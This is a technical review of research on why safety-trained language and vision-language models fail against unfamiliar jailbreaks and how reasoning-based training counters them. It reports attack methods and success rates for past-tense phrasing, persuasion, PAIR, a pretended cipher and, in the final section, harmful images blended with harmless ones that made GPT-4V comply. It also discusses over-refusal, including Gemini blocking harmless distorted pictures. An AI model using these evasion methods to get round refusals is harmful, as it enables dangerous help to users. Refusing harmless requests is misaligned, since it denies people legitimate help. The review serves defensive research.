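$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{train}}+d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

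The error $\epsilon$ is the attack success rate. The left-hand side gives it for the unfamiliar attack, and the right-hand side for requests like those in training. $d$ measures how far apart the two kinds of request are in the model's internal representations. $\lambda$ is the irreducible error, which would remain even under the best single rule the model could learn for both kinds of request.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model fails on 3% of familiar requests, the divergence is 0.40 and the irreducible error is 0.05. Its failure rate on the unfamiliar attack can then be at most 48%. If a different training method reduces the divergence to 0.10 without changing the other terms, the maximum falls to 18%. A developer can therefore lower the maximum by adding examples, which reduces the training error (already small here), or by improving the representations, which reduces the divergence.

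The bounds give only the highest possible failure rates, so in this example the first model might actually fail 5% of the time and the second 15%, both within their bounds. If the divergence were 0.95, the sum would exceed 1, and the bound would not rule out any failure rate. A developer also needs examples of the attack to estimate the divergence, and correct labels for them to estimate $\lambda$, so the bound can't be used to anticipate an attack that nobody has seen yet. And because the error counts only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would have an error of zero.

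Wang and colleagues judged the divergence from plots and did not calculate it for any of their models. They recorded the models' internal activations for each request at one of the later layers and used principal component analysis, which reduces thousands of numbers to the few directions along which the inputs vary most. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from the helpful requests. The unfamiliar attacks were separate from the plain harmful requests and overlapped with the helpful ones. Plots from three other layers looked similar.

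This suggests that the refusal-trained model treated disguised harmful requests much like ordinary ones, which would mean it failed to recognize their intent. But two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separable along a direction the plot leaves out, and a model may encode harm and the decision to refuse in different places. The researchers also plotted two models with stronger safety training, and in those plots every attack was separate from the helpful requests. Those models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for safety, so the difference may not come entirely from the training method.

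The sampling result and the plots can both be right. A model might usually process a disguised request as harmless even if it learned enough in pretraining to recognize the harm. If so, the solution is to make the model use that knowledge before it answers.

### Reasoning written to guidelines

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, which trains the model to write out its reasoning about a request before answering it. They built the training data in three steps.

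First, they put written guidelines before each harmful request and had GPT-4o respond. In the guidelines, they told GPT-4o to reason step by step, consider several approaches, and reflect on its reasoning at intervals. They also told it to give each reflection a safety score between 0 and 1 and to revisit those scores before writing the final answer.

A Llama 3.1 model then checked whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, and Llama Guard checked whether the final answer refused. Only responses that passed both checks stayed in the training set.

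Finally, they deleted the guidelines from the prompts and trained the model to produce both the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone. This technique, called context distillation, makes the model learn to reason this way without being told to. In use, the system shows the user only the final answer.

The book-club assistant shows why reasoning training might transfer better than training on bare refusals. Refusal training pairs "Tell me the ending of this novel" with a one-line apology, and this example fits both the wording rule and the intent rule. Reasoning training pairs the same request with a note that the person wants to know how the story turns out and that an answer would spoil it, which favours the intent rule. When someone later asks who is still alive on the last page, a model that has learned to write such notes could identify the question as another request for the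 ending.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the 8B model with the smaller training set. Reasoning alone cut the success rate of the pretend cipher attack from 50.0% to 2.5%, but it hardly changed the rate for the jailbreak templates, which fell from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered that rate to 11.0%, and adding the final revision lowered it to 4.5%.

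The paper's sample outputs help explain the gap. The model trained on reasoning alone wrote that a request involved illegal and harmful activity, then answered it. The version with safety scores gave its own draft a score of 0.0, the lowest possible, and delivered it anyway. A few examples don't show how common such failures were, but more than half of the remaining template attacks stopped working when the training data tied the final answer to the score, which suggests that they were frequent. Reasoning can help a model recognize harm without making it refuse, so training has to connect recognition to refusal.

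### How much the reasoning helped

The next table compares refusal training with the full reasoning method. Both used the larger training set and greedy decoding. The last row gives results for PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model repeatedly revises a request based on the target model's answers, making at least 60 attempts per request.

| Test | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
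|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 96.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Excluding PAIR, the average for unfamiliar attacks fell from 61.4% to 16.3% in the 8B model and from 69.1% to 15.3% in the 70B model. These falls of 45 and 54 points are close to the 46.3% and 54.8% that Wang and colleagues report. The amount of data cannot explain them, since the 8B model did much better after reasoning training on 800 harmful requests (24.0%) than after refusal training on 5,000. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models also improved on templates and the pretended cipher. However, a Gemma model trained on the smaller set still gave unsafe answers to 39% of plain harmful requests, more than after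 refusal training.

Past-tense questions and persuasion remained the weak points. Wang and colleagues think guidelines on historical context and users' intentions would help, because their own guidelines covered only how to reason, not what to look for. They tried a similar fix for PAIR, where most successful attacks set up a fictional role or scene. They added a guideline about staying alert in virtual situations and showed it to the models before each request. PAIR's success rate fell to 14% for the 8B reasoning model and 4% for the 70B one. For the refusal-trained models, it stayed at 96% at 8B and fell only from 94% to 84% at 70B.

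The reasoning models could use a new guideline that the refusal-trained models mostly could not, which is a real advantage. But the researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attacks it was meant to stop. A developer using this approach still has to discover each weakness first, as with harmful requests phrased in the past tense, even if fixing it now takes one sentence instead of several hundred training examples.

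It is also unclear whether the method draws out knowledge that Llama already had. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the training may have taught the 8B model more about what makes a request harmful. The refusal-trained model learned from GPT-4o too, but a short apology conveys very little. One test would be to have Llama write its own training examples under the same guidelines. If the gains persisted, there would be much stronger evidence that Llama already had the knowledge.

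Two existing methods did better than reasoning training without any written reasoning. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations in the way most likely to cause harmful answers and trains it to behave safely anyway. Representation rerouting changes the activations that accompany harmful output so that the model cannot continue producing it. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues applied their own method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the starting point for the published versions of both. On past-tense questions, the original model had an attack success rate of 21%. Reasoning training reduced it to 6%, and each of the other methods to 2%. The gap was larger on persuasion, where the rate was 32% for the original model, 26% after reasoning training, 4% after representation rerouting and 2% after latent adversarial training.

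There were only 50 persuasion requests, so 26% is thirteen successes and 2% is one, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. It weakens the case that refusals need explicit reasoning to generalise. Wang and colleagues regard their method as complementary to both and suggest combining them, but they did not test this.

The drawbacks are harder to assess. On average over tests of coding, mathematics and tool use, the reasoning models slightly outperformed the refusal-trained ones with the larger training set (51.4% against 49.1% for the 8B model). With the smaller set the gap was wide, mainly because the 8B refusal-trained model solved only 8% of the GSM-8K problems, while the reasoning model solved 67%. None of these tests measures over-refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is a serious omission because over-refusal rose steeply when Andriushchenko and Flammarion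 trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. A model trained to reflect carefully and then refuse in every harmful example might well become too cautious.

### Reasoning over written policies

Researchers at OpenAI had introduced a similar idea in 2024 under the name deliberative alignment. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe its steps. Each training prompt is labeled with a safety category, and each category has a written policy. A reasoning model receives the prompt with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and a response. The developer removes the policy, filters the results with a reward model and trains the target model on what is left. Reinforcement learning often follows. The main difference from the method of Wang and colleagues is that the policies state what is and isn't allowed, while Wang and colleagues'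 guidelines describe how to think.

Deliberative alignment made models more robust to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal, according to *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025). Because attacks keep changing after a model's release, the paper proposes that a reasoning model write its own guideline for a newly observed kind of attack and then learn to follow it without seeing it. A revised guideline can easily become too broad and make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack.

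Producing good reasoning about policies takes a lot of resources, and Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to do it without a specialised reasoning model. In their system, AIDSAFE, one copy of an open language model lists the possible intentions behind a request. Other copies then take turns correcting and extending a line of reasoning based on five safety policies, until they agree or run out of rounds. A final copy removes repetition and anything that conflicts with the policies. The researchers generated reasoning for 5,000 harmful and 5,000 general requests and used 9,000 of these examples to train two models with 7 billion parameters each.

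Higher is better in every row of the table below. "Ordinary" means training on the answers that came with the source datasets, without reasoning. The out-of-domain requests are 200 real user prompts that an automatic moderation system had scored highest.

| Measure (%) | Mistral, before | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, AIDSAFE | Qwen 2.5, before | Qwen 2.5, ordinary | Qwen 2.5, AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
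| Safe answers, out-of-domain requests | 31.00 | 33.50 | 85.95 | 95.50 | 59.42 | 96.50 |
| Safe answers, jailbreaks | 51.09 | 67.01 | 94.04 | 72.84 | 59.48 | 95.39 |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.80 | 87.60 | 91.84 | 99.20 | 98.00 | 93.60 |
| Knowledge questions correct | 35.42 | 31.38 | 34.51 | 75.78 | 55.73 | 60.52 |

The headline result, a rise from 31.00% to 85.95%, compares the AIDSAFE version with a Mistral model that had little safety training. The comparison with ordinary training, which reached only 33.50%, is more informative, and the gap is almost as wide. But the two training sets also differed in who wrote the final answers, and the ordinary answers seem to have been poor, since training on them lowered Qwen 2.5's safety from 95.50% to 59.42%. Some of AIDSAFE's advantage therefore probably comes from better answers rather than from the reasoning. Wang and colleagues avoided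 this problem by taking both kinds of training answer from GPT-4o.

Kumarage and colleagues did measure over-refusal, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that a model refuses. Qwen's rose from 0.8% to 6.4%, and its score on knowledge questions dropped by 15 points. For Mistral, AIDSAFE caused less over-refusal than ordinary training. When a single model wrote the reasoning, without the rounds of discussion, safety was about as good but over-refusal was clearly worse. So the discussion seems to have helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones more than it helped them refuse.

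### Unsafe answers after deliberative alignment

Pathmanathan and Huang studied the unsafe behavior that remains after deliberative alignment. They used seven reasoning models as teachers for six smaller models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then tested the students on three sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests. A bigger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student. Small teachers also hurt students' general performance, in one case cutting a 14-billion-parameter student's by about half.

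The trained students still gave unsafe answers, often after writing out some reasoning. When the researchers drew eight answers per request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had failed on a single try. A judge that occasionally misses an unsafe answer could not produce this result, so it is stronger evidence than one safe answer in 128. However, these models had already learned to reason about safety, so the result doesn't carry over directly to refusal-trained models.

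Pathmanathan and Huang looked for the source of the unsafe answers by comparing each student model before and after training. They ran the same request and answer through both versions and measured how similar the internal activations were at the last token. The activations were more similar for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which they took as a sign that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the original model.

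They then used this as a selection rule, keeping whichever of eight answers looked least like the original model's behaviour. Attack success fell by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on the three test sets. These must be relative changes, because the same results include a rise of 146.4% for another rule. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the rule still reduced attack success by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so that stage had not removed the remnant either. Llama Guard 3 provided the reward in that stage and also judged the test answers, which may have made the models look safer than they were.

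The link between unsafe answers and the original model is only an association, and the rule may simply be detecting refusals. Safety training changes refusals more than anything else, so a refusal will look unlike the original model almost by definition. The rule also lowered scores on mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%, a considerable drawback for users with harmless questions. There is good evidence that unsafe answers survive the training, but weaker evidence about where they come from.

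Deliberative alignment was still an improvement over ordinary instruction tuning. It reduced the PAIR attack's success rate from 68% to 18% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 88% to 68% on a Llama model with 1 billion. But Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found that defences that hold against individual attacks can fail when the attacks are combined, even in a model trained with deliberative alignment.

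Pathmanathan and Huang also tested whether they could use a model's confidence to pick out the safe answers. They scored each of the eight answers by self-certainty, a measure computed from the model's output probabilities, and kept the highest-scoring one. Attack success rose by 46.2%, 75.5% and 87.2% on the three test sets, while choosing at random changed it by less than 3%. Although the eight included safe answers, the models tended to be more certain of the unsafe ones.

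## What image mixup does to a model's certainty

Pathmanathan and Huang's self-certainty score measures how certain a model is about the words of its answer. A model can also be uncertain about what its input contains. This is easier to study with images, because a researcher can make an image more ambiguous by a known amount. Image mixup does this by blending two images into one.

### Blending pixels and labels

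A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Image mixup takes a weighted average of two grids of the same size:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two pictures, $\tilde{x}$ is the blend, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the first picture's share of the blend. The table shows the formula applied to three pixels, blending a photograph of a teapot with a photograph of a bicycle.

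| Pixel | Teapot | Bicycle | Blend, $\lambda=0.75$ | Blend, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 200 | 100 | 175 | 150 |
| Centre | 40 | 240 | 90 | 140 |
| Bottom right | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

In the equal blend, a dark centre pixel and a bright one average to a mid-grey that appears in neither photograph. Values of 130 and 150 would have given the same grey, so the blend alone doesn't determine the original values. In colour pictures, the formula applies to each of a pixel's three numbers.

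Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* to train image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They blended the labels as well as the pictures. A label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, so the blend with $\lambda=0.75$ gets 0.75 for "teapot" and 0.25 for "bicycle". The training program picks pairs at random and draws a new $\lambda$ for each batch, using a setting called $\alpha$ to control the draw. With a small $\alpha$, most blends stay close to one of the originals. With $\alpha=1$, every ratio is equally likely, and larger values favour equal blends.

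Zhang and colleagues wanted to address a problem that also affects refusal training. The average loss on training examples is a poor guide to how a model behaves on other inputs. A large network can memorise its examples and behave erratically between them. Blended images give the network examples in between and train it to change its predictions gradually from one class to the other. In one network, mixup cut the test error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

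Developers had long trained classifiers on rotated, flipped or noisy copies of pictures, which keep their original labels. Cut-and-paste mixing changes the label as well as the picture. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) replaced a rectangle in one picture with the same region of another and divided the label by area. If part of a cat picture replaces 40% of a dog picture, the new label is 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes the method as a cross between mixup and an older technique that masks out parts of a picture.

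In a cut-and-paste picture, each pixel comes from a single real photograph, and only the edges of the patch look wrong. Yun and colleagues called mixup's blends "locally ambiguous and unnatural" and thought this made it harder for the network to find the relevant part of an image. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one standard network had an error of 23.68% with neither method, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with cut-and-paste.

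### Two reasons to be unsure about a blend

The phrase "ambiguous and unnatural" describes two separate problems. An equal blend of a teapot and a bicycle contains evidence for both objects, so a network that must name one class has no right answer. Researchers call this data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. More training does not remove it, because a network that had seen a million blends could recognise the picture as half teapot and half bicycle but would still have no reason to choose one over the other.

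The blend also resembles few natural photographs, so a network trained only on natural ones has had no chance to learn what faint, overlapping outlines mean. The resulting uncertainty is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. It comes from a lack of relevant examples, and more examples can reduce it. For a safety-trained model, it corresponds to a gap in what the safety training covered.

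The amount of data uncertainty a blend creates depends on the question being asked. When the question is which object the picture shows, an equal blend of a teapot and another object gives no reason to choose one over the other. But a viewer who can make out the spout has little reason to doubt that the picture contains a teapot.

People find blends harder. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people blended CIFAR-10 pictures, told them which two classes each contained, and asked them to estimate the ratio and rate their confidence. Average confidence was 0.79 for blends with one picture at 90%, 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 for equal blends. The typical estimate for an equal blend was close to correct, but some pictures misled people badly. For example, participants judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. In a much smaller test, eight people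 could choose from all ten classes, and some gave weight to classes that were in neither picture.

### Entropy

Entropy expresses the doubt in a set of probabilities as one number. For a yes-or-no judgement in which "yes" has probability $p$, it is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and its unit is the bit. A model that gives "yes" 98% has an entropy of $0.98\times0.029+0.02\times5.64$, or about 0.14 bits. At 67% the sum is $0.67\times0.58+0.33\times1.60$, or about 0.91 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at 50%, and complete certainty gives 0.

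Entropy is far from linear in the probability of "yes". When that probability falls from 98% to 67%, entropy rises most of the way to its value for a coin toss, although "yes" is still about twice as likely as "no". Entropy also ignores which answer is more likely, so 67% for "yes" and 67% for "no" give the same figure. Nor does it separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A reading of 0.91 bits could come from a balanced blend that the network identifies correctly or from a picture unlike anything in its training data. A low reading doesn't guarantee that the network has identified the picture correctly either, because networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs.

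### Classifiers trained on blends

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in that bin, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0=0.06$.

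Ordinary training tends to make classifiers overconfident. Every label puts all its weight on one class, so the network never sees an example where it should be uncertain. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) found that blended labels reduce this overconfidence. With moderate mixing, one network's calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.019 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.049 to 0.035 on CIFAR-100. When every mixing ratio was equally likely, the error rose to 0.1 and 0.091 because the network had become underconfident.

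They also trained networks on blended pictures that kept the full label of the nearer original, and the calibration benefit disappeared. So the blended pictures did not teach the networks to be less certain unless the labels also reflected uncertainty. Collins and colleagues got a compatible result when they replaced mixup's labels with human judgements. Labels based only on people's estimates of the mixing ratio did not help, but labels that also reflected how unsure people were cut calibration error from 0.23 to 0.19.

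It is less clear whether training on blends gives better calibration than simpler fixes. One such fix, temperature scaling, divides a trained network's scores by a single number chosen using separate data, which makes all its predictions more or less confident without changing which class it predicts. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms an earlier finding that, after this correction, networks trained with mixup can be worse calibrated than ordinary ones. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports the opposite, that ordinary networks remain worse calibrated than mixup-trained ones even after the correction. It notes that earlier studies had combined mixup with several other techniques that affect calibration, which may explain the conflict. Averaging several networks usually improves calibration, but *Combining Ensembles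 and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that it worsens calibration for mixup-trained networks, because it makes their predictions even more underconfident.

A useful measure of uncertainty should be higher for out-of-distribution inputs, here pictures from outside the classifier's training set, than for familiar ones. Studies disagree more sharply about whether mixup improves this separation. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that it did, but Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found that it made the separation worse. The table gives AUROC, here the chance that a network is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar picture than a random familiar one.

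| Study | Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | STL-10 | ImageNet classes | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | STL-10 | Random noise | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Pinto and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pinto and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Pinto and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.84 |

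The two studies used different networks and datasets, so both could be right. But the large gain in the first study is for random noise, and the gain on real photographs is only about 0.03. Pinto and colleagues attribute the losses to the near absence of unblended pictures with full-strength labels in mixup training, which they say leads the network to make less confident predictions about everything, familiar or not. When they trained on clean pictures alongside blends, the AUROC was higher than with ordinary training on all three of their tests.

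### Classifiers that meet blends only at test time

A vision-language model that receives a blended picture from a user may never have seen one in training. The closest evidence for this case comes from another experiment by Pinto and colleagues. They took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes, blended each pair at 20 evenly spaced ratios, and measured the entropy of the predictions.

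The ordinary network's entropy was low at every ratio, even for equal blends. The mixup-trained network had high entropy at almost every ratio, including those where the blend was close to an original picture. Only the network trained on both clean and blended pictures had low entropy near the originals and high entropy in between, which is how a person might respond.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained with and without mixup on blended images. They found that the ordinary network more often predicted a class that was in neither picture. A classifier can therefore be nearly certain about a blend that looks ambiguous to people, and still be wrong.

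This suggests that unfamiliar pictures don't automatically make a model less certain, but the result may not carry over to vision-language models. The classifiers had ten possible answers, none of which was "two overlapping pictures", whereas a vision-language model can describe a blend in its own words. Its developer may also have trained its image encoder on blends.

### Three ways to measure a language model's uncertainty

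A classifier's entropy is easy to calculate because it outputs a probability for each class, but a language model outputs text, so researchers have three main ways to estimate how sure it is. For example, someone might show a model a blended image and ask whether it contains a teapot.

The most direct way to measure a model's uncertainty is to use its output probabilities. If the model gives the token "yes" a probability of 67% and "no" the rest, the entropy is 0.91 bits. For longer answers, researchers can average the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and a low average may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the answer.

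A researcher without that access can ask the question repeatedly, with random sampling, and count each answer. Seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers give an estimated entropy of 0.88 bits. This method requires many runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

The simplest way to measure a commercial model's uncertainty is to prompt for its stated uncertainty, given in words or as a score. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) instructs vision-language models to work through a problem, then give an answer and a percentage for their confidence. The instructions include a sample reply with a confidence of 80%, which could influence the percentage a model gives.

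Each method measures uncertainty about one question. A model may be sure that a picture contains a kitchen knife but unsure whether the person asking about it means harm. Low entropy on the first question is no evidence of low entropy on the second, so a study of intent recognition has to measure uncertainty about intent.

### How well stated uncertainty tracks error

A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues gave researchers a reason to rely on stated uncertainty. It found that, for models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than estimates based on the models' probabilities. But stated confidence could still be inaccurate. Other early work found that language models mostly reported confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right.

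Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures degraded with noise, blur or compression at five levels of severity. They used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. On the easy questions, all three models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy at every level. The gap tended to widen as the pictures got worse, most clearly on the hard questions. In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise to the picture, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

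Declining to answer sometimes helped by avoiding a wrong guess. Borszukovszki and colleagues also recorded eight cases in which Gemini's safety settings blocked a harmless picture, most likely because the model misclassified heavy distortion as explicit content. So an unfamiliar picture can cause over-refusal as well as a missed refusal.

Without access to the models' token probabilities, they could not tell whether those probabilities showed uncertainty that the stated confidence scores left out. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two measures in two open models with about 2 billion parameters each. The models chose from four options to identify the dishes in 100 food photographs, first undamaged and then with 18 kinds and degrees of damage. SmolVLM rarely produced a usable confidence score, while Qwen2-VL's average stated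 confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition.

Ferdous calculated the AUROC to test whether either signal could identify mistakes. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The error counts below follow from the accuracy figures.

| Condition (Qwen2-VL) | Errors in about 100 | Stated confidence | Token probability |
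|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Moderately dark | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The large gap on clean pictures means little because it rests on a single wrong answer. The results for moderate darkness and glare are better evidence that token probabilities contain information that the stated score leaves out. But neither signal worked well on the very dark pictures, where the model was guessing and a warning would have been most useful. Accuracy fell by 77 points there, while average token probability fell by about 6 and stated confidence by about 3.

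Calibration error can hide this kind of failure. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong.

Text-only models of similar size have the same weakness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, and that entropy calculated from a single answer separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentages do. It also cites evidence that models represent the likely correctness of an answer and the confidence they will state in perpendicular directions of their activations, so one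 can vary without the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read the internal estimate of accuracy and steer the stated score towards it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This method requires access to the model's activations, so researchers who can only send questions to a commercial service cannot use it.

When a model answers a question about an image, a single confidence score has to cover both what it saw and how it reasoned. *VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that expectations learned from text can outweigh doubt about the image. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana in a dark photograph can confidently answer "yellow" without having made out any colour. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to train the model to report separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning.

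The training lowers calibration error, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that it does not make the scores reflect more closely how the model reached its answer. In tests on Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, stated confidence was linked less strongly to visual evidence than to reasoning or the final answer. The scores that GPT-4V gave to blended harmful images are also self-reported, so a lower score does not by itself show that blending made the model less sure of what it saw.

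## Mixed images and GPT-4V's uncertainty about intent

In *Playing the Fool*, Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, to rate how malicious image requests were and how uncertain it was about each rating. For ordinary photographs of dangerous things, GPT-4V gave high maliciousness ratings with low uncertainty, and it gave almost no harmful answers. When the researchers blended a harmless picture into the photograph, its stated uncertainty was about six times as high and it gave many more harmful answers.

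The researchers conclude that safety alignment teaches a model to refuse plain harmful inputs, but that a blended picture is out-of-distribution and leaves the model too unsure of the malicious intent to refuse it. Their evidence that blending weakened GPT-4V's refusals is fairly good, but their evidence about why is much thinner.

The requests came from AdvBench-M, a public set that sorts harmful requests into categories and supplies images for each. Jeong and colleagues took the harmful subject out of the text and showed it in a picture instead. In the same way, the harmless request "How do I repair a bicycle?" would become a photograph of a bicycle with a question about how to repair the object shown. The researchers then altered the picture, either with ordinary augmentation (rotating it, skewing it or adding noise) or by combining it with a second picture through image mixup or cutting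 and pasting.

Because each mixed image contains two subjects, the researchers reworded the question to ask about both. GPT-4 received only text, so for that model they merged the harmful word with an unrelated one into a made-up word.

### How malicious, and how uncertain

The ratings below are averages on scales from 0 to 10, and all of them come from the explosives category.

| Model and input | Maliciousness | Stated uncertainty |
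|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original text | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, merged word (first method) | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, merged word (second method) | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4V, original picture | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4V, ordinary augmentation | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4V, blend with a picture of a printed word | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4V, blend with a photograph | 6.7 | 7.1 |

Every alteration lowered the maliciousness score by roughly three points and raised uncertainty by at least four. Jeong and colleagues take this to mean that the models struggled to recognise the malicious intent. But GPT-4V still gave the blended requests an average maliciousness score of 6.7, well above the middle of the scale.

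Very different sets of scores can also have the same average, and the paper doesn't report their spread. An average of 6.7 could mean that GPT-4V gave two-thirds of the blends a 10 and the rest a 0, missing the harm completely in a third of cases. It could also mean that GPT-4V gave nearly every blend a 7, half-recognising the harm in nearly every case.

The prompt that asked for the ratings may have influenced them. According to *Supplementary Material for Playing the Fool*, it showed the required format with a sample reply that gave a maliciousness of 7 and an uncertainty of 8. GPT-4V's averages for the photographic blends were close to these, at 6.7 and 7.1. Its scores for the original pictures were very different, so it did not simply copy the sample. But when an input is hard to judge, a model may still give scores closer to the only example it was given, which would affect the blends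 most. Repeating the test with different sample numbers would show how large the effect is.

GPT-4V also rated the requests in separate conversations from those in which it answered them. A model can identify a request as harmful when asked to assess it and still comply when a user makes the request, so the ratings don't establish what GPT-4V detected while writing its answers. The text and image ratings are not strictly comparable, because only the scoring prompt for text presented the task as safety research.

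In the text experiment, Jeong and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could read the merged words by asking it to recover the originals. They scored its answers by cosine similarity to the original words, a measure of closeness in meaning with a maximum of 1. Averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across seven categories and five ways of merging. They give no figure for pairs of unrelated words, so it is hard to say how good 0.81 is, but at 0.99 GPT-4 must have nearly always found the right word. This fits mismatched generalisation better than the idea that GPT-4 did not know what the request was about.

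### A shift in another model's image encoder

GPT-4V's internal activations are not public, so Jeong and colleagues examined LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They ran its image encoder on pictures of three dangerous subjects, pictures of three harmless household or personal objects, and blends of the two kinds. When they plotted the results, the blends were clearly separate from the original harmful pictures. They argue that such a shift takes a picture out of the region that safety training covered.

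The plot confirms that the encoder represents a blend differently from its source, as expected of any working encoder. It doesn't show whether the blend lost the features a language model needs to recognise danger. It also can't show which region safety training covered, because it contains no safety data.

LLaVA is also poorly suited to this purpose. In the same study, LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 87% of the explosives requests with the unblended picture. Because it rarely refused even then, it offers little evidence about how a shift in its encoder could disable refusals. At most, the plot suggests that something similar might happen in GPT-4V's encoder, which may differ in design and training.

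### Refusals and harmful answers by category

The next table shows how GPT-4V responded to the original pictures, to FigStep-Pro and to the blends. FigStep-Pro, the strongest competing attack, puts the words of a request into images. The three middle columns give attack success rates in percent, and the last gives the average harmfulness of the answers to blends, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10.

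| Category | Requests | Original | FigStep-Pro | Blended | Harmfulness, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 30 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 7.1 |
| Drugs | 30 | 0 | 17 | 23 | 3.9 |
| Firearms | 17 | 12 | 25 | 47 | 7.2 |
| Hacking | 19 | 5 | 32 | 74 | 4.0 |
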